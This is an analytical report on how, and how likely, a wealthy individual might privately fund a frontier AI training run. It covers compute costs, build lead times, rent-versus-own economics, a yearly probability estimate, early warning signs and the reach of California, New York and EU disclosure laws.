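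By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute calls for about 3.5 times the training data. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web has around 500 trillion words of unique text, and that images, video and sound could plausibly triple the supply. So there is enough raw data for several more tenfold increases in compute. Good examples of expert work are scarcer, because experts must take time to write and check them.

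### Whose chips a patron would be using

Factories can't make many more chips within a few months, so a patron who buys during a shortage mostly takes chips from other customers and raises the price for everyone.

A patron could still speed up frontier AI by outbidding smaller developers and other users for compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. But the share outside the frontier is shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding compute a third faster than the world does, their combined share will double from about 20 to 40 per cent in two and a half years.

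Giving the money to a leading AI company would probably change less. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's building plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. If that is right, another billion dollars for Anthropic would mostly replace money that other investors would have provided.

### A year for every tenfold step

Lead time is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI estimates that it grows by about a year each time the investment increases tenfold.

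| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

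Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and raises the wait from almost nothing to between four and five years, which gives the estimate of a year per step.

Epoch AI's larger argument is that investors fund AI one step at a time because they don't know what the next generation will earn. They wait to see how each product sells before deciding on the next step, so longer lead times delay each decision. When Epoch AI made its estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

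The estimate is rough. Epoch AI uses eight months per step elsewhere in the same analysis and calls four months plausible. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI had its first cluster running in 122 days. The argument covers a lab's total compute, so training runs could keep growing for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

The forecast has not held so far. OpenAI's spending on compute is set to triple in 2026 instead of slowing down. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but on current plans it should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Patrons still have to plan for construction that takes years.

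A patron who already believes in the project can order the second data centre without waiting to see how the first model sells. This removes the delay investors would cause, but not the time needed to build the data centre and connect it to power.

### Starting from nothing

Suppose a patron decides in December 2026 to build a site as large as the biggest one then running, and construction takes two years. The largest site's capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, the largest site would have about 11 times the capacity of the patron's by the time the patron's opens.

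To match the leader on opening day, the patron must order a bigger site, which takes longer to build, and meanwhile the leader grows further. The cost of the largest site has been rising 2.2-fold a year. If a $38 billion site takes two years and every tenfold increase in cost adds another, then

wait = 2 + log₁₀(2.2^wait)

which gives a wait of three years and a price of about $420 billion. That is nearly twice what even Elon Musk could raise in three years in the standard case. The calculation assumes that the leaders keep up their pace until the end of 2029, which they may not manage. But even if they slow down a good deal, a newcomer has to aim well beyond the current leader.

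Renting avoids the wait for new capacity because the owner has already built it. Anthropic started using SpaceX's chips in the month it signed the lease. A patron who needs capacity soon should expect to pay a premium for it.

A company with a brilliant idea still needs money for compute. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and was rumoured to be working on models that keep learning while in use. According to a reply under *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, such a company would still need $35 billion to $45 billion and at least a year to build a frontier system of 2026. By then, competitors that already have the compute might have heard of the idea or found it themselves. Something similar happened to OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, when DeepSeek released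 a rival, R1, about four months after o1's preview.

### Spending now or waiting

The same progress that lets rivals catch up also lets a funder save money by waiting. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 a year, a $10 billion result costs $3.3 billion after one year and $1.1 billion after two. According to Epoch AI, chips have also become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the two-year figure would fall to roughly $660 million.

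A patron who rents can't rely on the second saving. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Someone who waited those five months would have paid 38 per cent more per hour but, at the usual rate of progress, would have needed 37 per cent fewer hours, so the bill would still have been 13 per cent smaller.

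The first year of waiting saves $6.7 billion and the second only $2.2 billion, so at some point the patron should stop waiting. If having the result a year sooner is worth v to the patron, waiting is worthwhile as long as the cost is falling at a rate of more than v a year. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it is always falling at a yearly rate of 1.1 times its current level (1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3). The patron should therefore start when the run costs about nine-tenths of v.

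| Value of having the result a year sooner | Best wait | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 26 months | $0.9 billion |
| $2 billion | 19 months | $1.8 billion |
| $5 billion | 9 months | $4.6 billion |
| $11 billion or more | None | $10 billion |

For a leading company, v can easily be large enough to justify spending at once. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a company growing like that could lose far more than $11 billion by falling a year behind. A patron with no customers has no such revenue to protect, so v has to come from something else, such as fear of what a rival would do with the lead, and v shrinks if the idea leaks before the year is up.

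### Why the frontier doesn't get cheaper

A funder who waits can achieve a given result more cheaply, but frontier training remains expensive. Epoch AI argues that better algorithms are likely to increase total spending on compute. They make large training runs more worthwhile, because the same run produces a better model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers can use them in place of other things, including people's work.

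When the price of an AI service falls, total spending on it depends on how much more customers use it. If the price halves, spending rises by 50 per cent if use triples, but falls by 25 per cent if use grows by only half.

The main evidence is that spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. That rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise. Epoch AI also points out that spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of American GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy for the next 25 years, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Once most people had what they needed, a lower price mainly saved them money. Epoch AI expects AI spending to avoid this decline because AI could do so many kinds of work.

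In late 2026, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI services had plunged and usage had surged, but that growth in business spending had slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing down the most. This looks more like the later history of computers than Epoch AI would have expected.

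However, developers and cloud companies are still buying chips rapidly. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to late October, up 110 per cent in a year. Customers eventually have to pay for those chips. Until spending on chips slows too, a patron who waits two years will be able to afford last year's frontier but will be further from affording the new one.

### The cheap follower

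DeepSeek's V3 seemed to show that a patron could ignore most of this. In the model's December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The run took about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

The sum covers the final run, including post-training. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it counts an assumed rent for the chips instead of the far larger cost of buying them. At $50,000 each, as in the H100 campus, the 2,048 chips would cost about $100 million. If final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of DeepSeek's research compute, as Denain and Wu found for three other companies, the compute behind V3 would have cost roughly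 $25 million to $60 million.

V3 was still an advance. Epoch AI says it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute. One reason is that V3 uses only about a twentieth of its weights for each token, while Llama uses all of its weights. Epoch AI considers the reduction impressive but in line with the long-run trend.

DeepSeek also published its methods, and most of them should work in larger models too. A laboratory with a hundred times the compute could adopt them and move further ahead. Other shortcuts, such as distillation, help only developers who are behind. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger model's answers, so someone must already have built the stronger one.

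As of late 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are some months behind the leading closed ones. In September 2026, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared 11 open-weight models with 8 closed ones. At a given level of ability, as measured by one widely used index, the cheapest open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the closed-model cost.

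This makes the cheap follower's route much less attractive to a patron. A model near the frontier costs $0.2 billion to $2 billion to develop, and the patron can download a similar one for free. Developing one adds little to the progress of AI, but it makes sense if the patron wants a trained team, full knowledge of what went into the model, or access that nobody can cut off.

Nor has following stayed cheap for DeepSeek. It raised more than $20 billion in 2026, roughly 4,000 times the published cost of V3's run.

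### Renting or owning

Owning an H100 for a year costs about $17,000, if it loses value at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting one for a year was cheaper than that at October 2025's price ($14,900) but more expensive at March 2026's ($20,600).

The gap is larger for newer chips. CFi's *Core AI Indicator Not Yet Flashing Red* (2026) reports that the rent for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, and that cloud companies earn back the price of their chips in about nine months. That payback time is consistent with the price list. A B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so it accounts for about $57,000 of a new site's cost. Rented constantly at $8.92 an hour, it would bring in that amount in just under nine months, before running costs.

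A patron can compare the two with one ratio:

share of the time the chips must be busy = hourly cost of owning / hourly rent

Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt site imply that owning a B200 chip costs about $1.50 an hour, or $2.30 if the chips become obsolete after three years. At a rent of $8.92 an hour, owning is cheaper than renting if the chips are busy more than 17 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on how long they remain useful. If rents halve, that threshold rises to between a third and a half. The $8.92 rent is a spot price for small amounts, and nobody could rent out a whole gigawatt at that price.

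Idle chips are the main danger for an owner. A patron might buy a $38 billion site, train one model for three months, and leave it idle for the rest of the year. If the site lost value as fast as its hardware, owning it for the year would cost nearly $11 billion, while renting one for three months would have cost around $4 billion. If a tenant had used the site for the other nine months, owning would have been cheaper.

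It is uncertain whether there will be tenants. Nvidia said customers were renewing leases on its old Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to *Nvidia's Earnings Call* (2026) from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. Older chips had kept their value far better than most people expected. TMTPost's *Nvidia B200 Spot Rents Up 28% in Half a Year* reports that rents rose 22 per cent on one-year contracts and 14 per cent on two-year contracts over the same six months to November.

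But the last weeks of 2026 brought signs of a surplus. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggests that some start-ups had committed to more than they could use. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic is handing back chips and that SpaceX has cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11. CFi found spot rents broadly stable apart from one small drop, but noted that Nvidia had promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers. Nvidia has also started shipping its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin.

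Prices rose for six months and then fluctuated for a few weeks, which doesn't settle the matter but does make a long commitment riskier. According to SemiAnalysis, landlords used the shortage to ask for longer contracts and larger advance payments, and some customers agreed to pay more than 20 per cent upfront on deals of over four years. A renter who signs for that long takes on much of an owner's risk but has nothing to sell at the end. A patron who wants to train one model would do better to pay more per hour for a short lease, if one is available.

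### One giant run or many experiments

A patron with $1 billion of compute could put it all into a single run. Putting half into experiments would halve the final run and raise the removable loss by 11 per cent, unless the experiments doubled the run's efficiency. The whole field takes about seven and a half months to achieve a doubling. If nine-tenths went to experiments, they would have to yield a tenfold improvement to make up for the smaller run, which takes the field two years.

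That may favour the single run for a follower, which can use other people's published methods for free. But a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and a newcomer doesn't yet know which methods its own team can get to work. Epoch AI mentions this as another reason to scale up in steps.

Suppose a new method has a 20 per cent chance of working at full scale, a full run costs $10 billion, and success is worth $30 billion. Going straight to the full run returns $6 billion on average, for an expected loss of $4 billion. If a $1 billion pilot could show whether the method works, the patron would pay for the full run only one time in five. The expected gain would then be 0.2 × ($30 billion − $10 billion) − $1 billion, or $3 billion. These figures are illustrative, and real pilots are less conclusive. A pilot also takes time, so it is worth less to a patron racing competitors.

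Experiments also suit a patron because small ones can run on scattered or older chips, which a developer spending less than $30 million can usually rent with almost no wait. But experiments need more researchers for each dollar of compute.

They also make it possible to work on methods that few others are funding. By the power law, every tenfold increase in compute gives the same percentage improvement. The next tenfold increase costs $90 million for a method that has never had more than $10 million, compared with $9 billion for the standard approach, which has already had $1 billion runs. Most neglected methods will turn out not to be worth funding, but a patron could test a hundred of them for that $9 billion.

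### A checklist for the patron's dollar

A patron's dollar is likely to do more than a company's when:

- the patron can wait until a run costs less than a year's head start is worth, and has no shareholders asking for a product in the meantime;
- chips or a site come up for sale suddenly, and one person can agree to the deal within days;
- the method is neglected, so that a tenfold increase in its budget still costs only millions;
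- the patron wants the result to exist and doesn't need to own it, because then a leaked idea still counts as a success;
- an experienced team is already in place and short of compute;
- other people will rent the chips when the team isn't using them.

It is likely to do less when:

- the project starts with no site, no staff and a plan to match today's leader, who will have moved on before it opens;
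- the aim is a model that people can already download for nothing;
- the money goes to a laboratory that other investors are eager to fund;
- the whole budget depends on one run of an untested method;
- the laboratory has no customers, so that its chips earn nothing between training runs and the next model needs another gift;
- the patron has to pay tax on shares sold to raise the money, a cost that a company spending its own cash avoids.

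## Estimating how likely it is, and spotting it early

Investors committed about $200 billion to Anthropic in 2026, roughly twice what even Elon Musk could raise in a year in the standard case. As long as ordinary investors are this eager, a laboratory they like hardly needs a billionaire patron.

### When others would have paid anyway

| Date | Investors paid | Value of Anthropic | Share of the company |
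|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | $107 billion | about $1.5 trillion | about 7% |

The figures for the first three rounds come from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. Anthropic (2026) announced the fourth, led by investment firms including Sequoia. Cloud providers had already promised about $15 billion of it, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation*. The rounds grew thirtyfold in twenty months, yet Anthropic never sold more than about 8 per cent of itself at a time. A patron who wanted a real say in the company would have been competing with investors who accepted a small stake.

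Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its November IPO. It sold 980 million at $83, plus another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The public sale alone raised $17 billion more than the original plan would have at its top price. A patron who got $1 billion of those shares mostly crowded out other investors willing to pay the same price. A patron who buys shares on the stock exchange adds even less, because the money goes to the previous owner.

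Patrons matter more when ordinary investors won't fund a project. The $124 million round that Jaan Tallinn led for Anthropic in 2021 was less than a thousandth of what investors committed to the company in 2026, but few people wanted to fund such a company in 2021. Someone else might have stepped in, though nobody can check. Patrons can also make a difference by funding neglected methods, since increasing a small budget tenfold may cost only $90 million.

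Investors could also lose confidence in AI. *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that investors bought Anthropic's shares despite growing concern about a possible AI bubble. In the earlier example of a $200 billion payoff, if a crash lowered investors' estimate of the chance of success from 6 per cent to 2 per cent, projects costing $4 billion to $12 billion would need a patron again.

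The same crash would shrink most patrons' fortunes, so this reply to crowding out is strongest for one or two of the very richest people, or for someone who sold early. A $376 billion fortune that lost half its value would still yield about $22 billion in a year, enough to pay for any project in that range.

### Why a willing patron may still not start

Buying into an existing laboratory has become much easier. Anthropic was the first major AI laboratory to list its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on the first day, so someone who bought at the opening had lost 13 per cent by the close. But that person could sell the next morning, which the owner of a half-built data centre can't do. Anyone who mainly wants to profit from AI will probably buy shares, leaving people who want control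 or dislike how the existing laboratories behave to fund their own projects.

Boards and shareholders are a weaker obstacle than they look, at least for people who hold enough votes. Tesla's board invested in xAI even though a shareholder vote had fallen short of a majority. Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions, and that Meta responded with a new class of stock. Boards have restrained patrons more by limiting their borrowing, as with Tesla's cap on Musk's loans. Someone like Jeff Bezos, who can't outvote Amazon's other shareholders, would need their support to spend the company's money on a personal project, but he can sell his own shares without anyone's permission.

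A wealth tax would directly reduce spendable wealth. A one-off tax of 5 per cent, for example, would cost $5 billion on every $100 billion of shares, more than two-fifths of the $11.7 billion that the standard case yields in a year.

A patron also has to consider that the government might forbid the project. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

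California may move sooner. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) sets out recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares AI laws up to June 2026, had found that fewer legislators were supporting shutdown powers, so opinion seems to have shifted within months.

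Suppose a project takes three years, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance (again illustrative) of a ban that ends it. The project then has a 73 per cent chance of being allowed to finish. If it needed a 5 per cent chance of technical success to break even without that risk, it now needs 6.9 per cent. The owner couldn't count on reselling the chips either, because a ban would affect other buyers too. A diversified investor can accept that risk more easily than a patron with one large site. But a cap that slowed only the leading laboratories would help a newcomer, because the leaders would advance more slowly.

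### From conditions to a yearly probability

The event to estimate is a new AI project that one person pays for out of a personal fortune, large enough for a frontier training run on rented chips. Four things have to be true of someone for it to happen, so a first estimate multiplies them:

expected projects a year = N × w × u × c

N is the number of people with enough money, w is the yearly chance that each becomes willing to spend it on AI, u is the chance that no existing laboratory suits that person, and c is the chance of getting the chips.

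For illustration, if 20 people each have a 3 per cent chance of being willing, a 30 per cent chance of finding no laboratory that suits them and a 50 per cent chance of getting chips, the expected number of projects is 0.09 a year, or one every 11 years. The chance of at least one project is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)²⁰, or 8.6 per cent, in a given year and 36 per cent over five years.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other three alone.

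| Input | Low value | Projects a year | High value | Projects a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 2 | 0.009 | 30 | 0.135 |
| Chance that each becomes willing | 1% | 0.03 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Chance that no existing laboratory suits | 10% | 0.03 | 60% | 0.18 |
| Chance of getting chips | 25% | 0.045 | 90% | 0.16 |

The formula gives one project every 2,000 years when all four inputs are at their low values, and more than three every two years when all are at their high values. Because the range is so wide, anyone quoting the 8.6 per cent should also say where the inputs came from.

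The low value of N is the number of people who could pay for a one-gigawatt cluster within a year. If the other inputs stay the same, the yearly chance of a project that size is under 1 per cent. The chance is probably lower still, because a larger bill should make people less willing to pay.

The estimate for willingness is the least firm of the four, and past cases provide only a rough check on it. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and Bezos started Prometheus in 2025. Two people out of about 20 in four years is 2.5 per cent a year, close to the 3 per cent in the example. But neither project clearly counts as the event being estimated, because outside investors supplied most of xAI's money and Bezos has not said how much of Prometheus's was his. Even a count of zero wouldn't rule out much, because at a true rate of 0.75 events a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none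 in four years.

The formula also leaves out people who spend the money of companies they control, as Musk and Zuckerberg do. The chance that one person will decide to fund a huge AI project, with their own money or a company's, should be much higher than 8.6 per cent.

### Why the conditions move together

The four inputs aren't independent, so multiplying them is incorrect. In a boom, more people are rich and excited enough to pay, but chips are scarce and existing laboratories offer plenty of ways to invest; the reverse is true in a slump.

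Suppose half of all years are booms and half are slumps:

| | People | Willing | No laboratory suits | Chips | Projects a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 30 | 4% | 10% | 30% | 0.036 |
| Slump | 10 | 2% | 50% | 70% | 0.070 |
| Average of each column | 20 | 3% | 30% | 50% | 0.053 |

The average inputs are the same as in the first example, but the expected number of projects falls from 0.09 to 0.053. With these invented numbers, a patron is also about twice as likely to appear in a slump as in a boom. That could easily reverse if fortunes fell further or patrons became fearful too.

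Willingness to spend billions on AI often comes from distrust of the people already building it, as it did for Musk with Google and then with OpenAI. This connection raises the estimate. If 80 per cent of willing patrons reject every existing laboratory, instead of 30 per cent, the original example gives 0.24 projects a year.

Patrons also influence one another. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is willing, and in the tenth a frightening breakthrough makes each of the 20 people 30 per cent likely to act. The average willingness is still 3 per cent and the long-run number of projects is still 0.09 a year, but the chance of at least one project in a randomly chosen year drops to 6 per cent because projects tend to arrive together. They probably do cluster in this way, since most patrons care about what rivals are doing.

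A 5 to 20 per cent chance per year seems reasonable for a billionaire privately funding a frontier run on rented chips, though both ends of that range involve a lot of guesswork. The estimate should change with new information, some of which is public.

### Signs, from first to last

The earliest public sign may be a filing about shares. American public companies disclose insiders' pre-arranged selling plans in their next quarterly report, and sales under a plan can't begin for 90 days, so outsiders can sometimes learn of a sale before it happens. Companies also disclose the shares that directors and officers have pledged for loans, but usually only once a year.

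These filings don't show what the money is for. Bezos, for example, has sold shares for years to pay for rockets. The filings also miss anyone who already has cash or whose wealth is in a private company. Liang Wenfeng paid for DeepSeek from a hedge fund in China, so no American filing would have revealed his funding.

Hiring is the next sign, because a laboratory needs researchers before it can use many chips. Well-known people leave their jobs within weeks of each other, or recruiters start offering unusual pay. But a private company can keep quiet for some time. Prometheus already had nearly 100 employees when The New York Times first reported on it in November 2025. A burst of hiring also doesn't identify who is paying, because a new venture-backed start-up looks much the same from outside.

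Land purchases and power permits can give a year or more of warning if the patron builds a new data center. Local governments publish planning applications, and gas turbines generally need air permits. But the applicant may be an unfamiliar company, and the application may not name its owner. Reusing an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis, shortens the warning to a few months.

Chip orders are hard to spot. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Nvidia's data-centre sales alone now exceed $100 billion a quarter, so a buyer would have to spend more than $10 billion in a quarter to trigger disclosure. The hardware for a one-gigawatt site costs $30 billion, or $7.5 billion a quarter if spread over a year, so the order could go undisclosed.

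Satellite images arrive late but are difficult to fake. They show buildings going up, then cooling equipment and electrical substations, which let analysts estimate how much power a site will use. They can't show whose model the chips are training, so pictures of the Colossus sites would not have revealed that Anthropic was a tenant.

A patron who rents computing capacity leaves no trace in the last three places, and a newcomer would most likely rent for a single run. Observers then have to rely on share filings, hiring and whatever the provider publishes. SpaceX disclosed its lease to Anthropic, but a smaller contract with a private cloud company might stay secret.

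Watching for two signs from the same person is much more useful than collecting every large share sale by a billionaire, because no single sign is strong evidence. In the original example, each of the 20 people has a 0.45 per cent chance of starting a project in a given year. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of patrons make an unusually large share sale beforehand, while only 5 per cent of the others make one in any year. Seeing such a sale multiplies the odds by 16, which raises that person's chance to 6.7 per cent. If the same person then hires a team of frontier researchers, and a patron is 20 times as likely to do that as anyone else, the chance reaches 59 per cent.

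### Which laws would reach the laboratory

Disclosure laws could replace some of this guesswork. But American states wrote theirs with large companies in mind, so they are poorly suited to a laboratory with one funder and no revenue.

| Law | In force in December 2026 | Training compute | A laboratory with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Over 10²⁶ operations | Lighter duties, and no fines under the act |
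| New York's RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Lighter duties, and no ownership disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Yes | 10²⁵ operations, or less if officials designate the model | Full duties if the developer offers the model in the EU |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to meet. That much compute costs between $105 million and $210 million at the rental rates used to price Grok 4's run, and post-training counts toward the total. Anyone who has started such a run is a "frontier developer", but only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers".

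The wording of the revenue test matters a great deal for patrons because it adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An affiliate is any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A laboratory that Musk or Zuckerberg set up with personal cash would therefore appear to count as large from its first day, because of SpaceX's or Meta's revenue. The same laboratory under a retired founder who controls no other company would count as small, even if it had ten times as many chips.

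It is less clear whether gifts count, because the law doesn't define gross revenue. Non-profits usually record donations as revenue, so a $600 million gift might qualify a charity as large, while $600 million paid for shares in a company would not count.

Even a small frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a model, such as the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But only large developers must publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and only they face the act's fines of up to $1 million per violation.

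A patron who doesn't need customers could avoid the publication duty by keeping the model in-house, because the duty starts only when a developer makes the model available to a third party. Outsiders would then learn about the model only from staff or after an incident. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would protect no one at a laboratory that hired nobody for that job, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

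New York's RAISE Act comes closest to requiring a laboratory to disclose its patron. From 2027, large frontier developers must tell the state's financial regulator who owns them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. For a private company, that means anyone who owns 5 per cent or more, according to PolicyRisk. But the act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, so a laboratory below it doesn't have to disclose its owners. The act also covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. It would not apply to a patron who trained a model in Texas and used it only there. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

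Illinois has a similar law that also starts on 1 January 2027, and from 2028 it will require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test. As CSIS describes it, developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and attack. The European AI Office can also designate smaller models. At Grok 4's compute rental rates, 10²⁵ operations cost only $10 million to $21 million, so nearly every project on the price list would qualify. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with no turnover could still be fined up to €15 million. Again, a model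 kept private could escape these duties, because they apply to developers that put a model on the European market.

California could close some of these gaps soon. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier and large developers, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders can't easily verify a private company's revenue, but they can at least see a large data centre. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, also says California still has to settle which companies to cover. The recommendations of 18 November go further and would apply baseline standards to all AI companies.

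Congress might first stop states from regulating AI development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced, that would create a federal framework and override state laws on developing AI models for three years. If the draft became law, Congress's definition of a developer would determine whether a patron's laboratory had to disclose anything in the United States.
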